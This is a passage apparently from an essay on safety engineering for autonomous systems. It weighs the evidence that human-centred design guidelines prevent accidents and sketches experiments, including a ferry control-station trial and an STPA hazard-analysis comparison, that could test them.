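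*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) cites a question from the safety researchers McDermid and Rae: "How did systems get so safe despite inadequate and inadequately applied techniques?" Perhaps experienced engineers, cautious operators and lessons from past accidents account for much of the safety credited to formal methods. If so, a company that rarely uses guidelines may still build safe machines. This is less reassuring for autonomous systems, since few people have long experience of designing or supervising them.

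The best evidence of fewer deaths in actual use is for a single device, the ground proximity warning in airliners. Its record is good evidence that a well-chosen warning can save lives, but much weaker support for several hundred general recommendations, some of which conflict.

### What a convincing study would need

In an experiment, researchers could ask several design teams to design the same system, such as a remote control station for the ferry Estelle. All the teams would carry out a hazard analysis, but only half would receive human-centred guidelines. Operators would then face the same simulated emergencies without knowing which group had designed their station, and the researchers would count the operators' dangerous mistakes.

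The experiment would need many teams on each side. With only one on each, the team with guidelines might produce the better station because its members were more experienced designers. The need for so many teams is probably one reason nobody has done the experiment.

Such a study would also need many emergencies. Suppose operators make a dangerous mistake in 10% of emergencies with an ordinary station and in 5% with one that follows the guidelines (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 435 emergencies with each kind of station. In practice they would need more, because results from the same operator or station tend to be similar.

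Real accidents are too rare for this kind of comparison, but companies could use events that happen more often. A company with several identical ferries could introduce a redesigned control station on one ferry at a time and compare how quickly operators respond to alarms. Staggering the change would help separate its effect from the effects of the season and operators' growing experience. The company should rely on automatic records rather than staff reports, since staff who have just heard a talk about safety may report more near misses even if no more occur.

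A smaller experiment could test whether guidelines improve hazard analysis. Researchers could choose an autonomous system with a known history of incidents and give its original design to 20 teams that had never heard of those incidents. Ten teams would use STPA alone, and ten would use STPA with a set of human-centred questions, such as the seven that Larwood and colleagues wrote for AI that informs people. Both groups would have the same number of hours.

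The researchers could then count how many of the real incidents each team had foreseen. This would avoid a weakness of the walker study, in which nobody knew how many hazards both analyses had missed. They should also count false leads, because a team that lists 300 hazards will foresee more incidents than one that lists 30, but may leave its engineers no time to deal with the serious ones.
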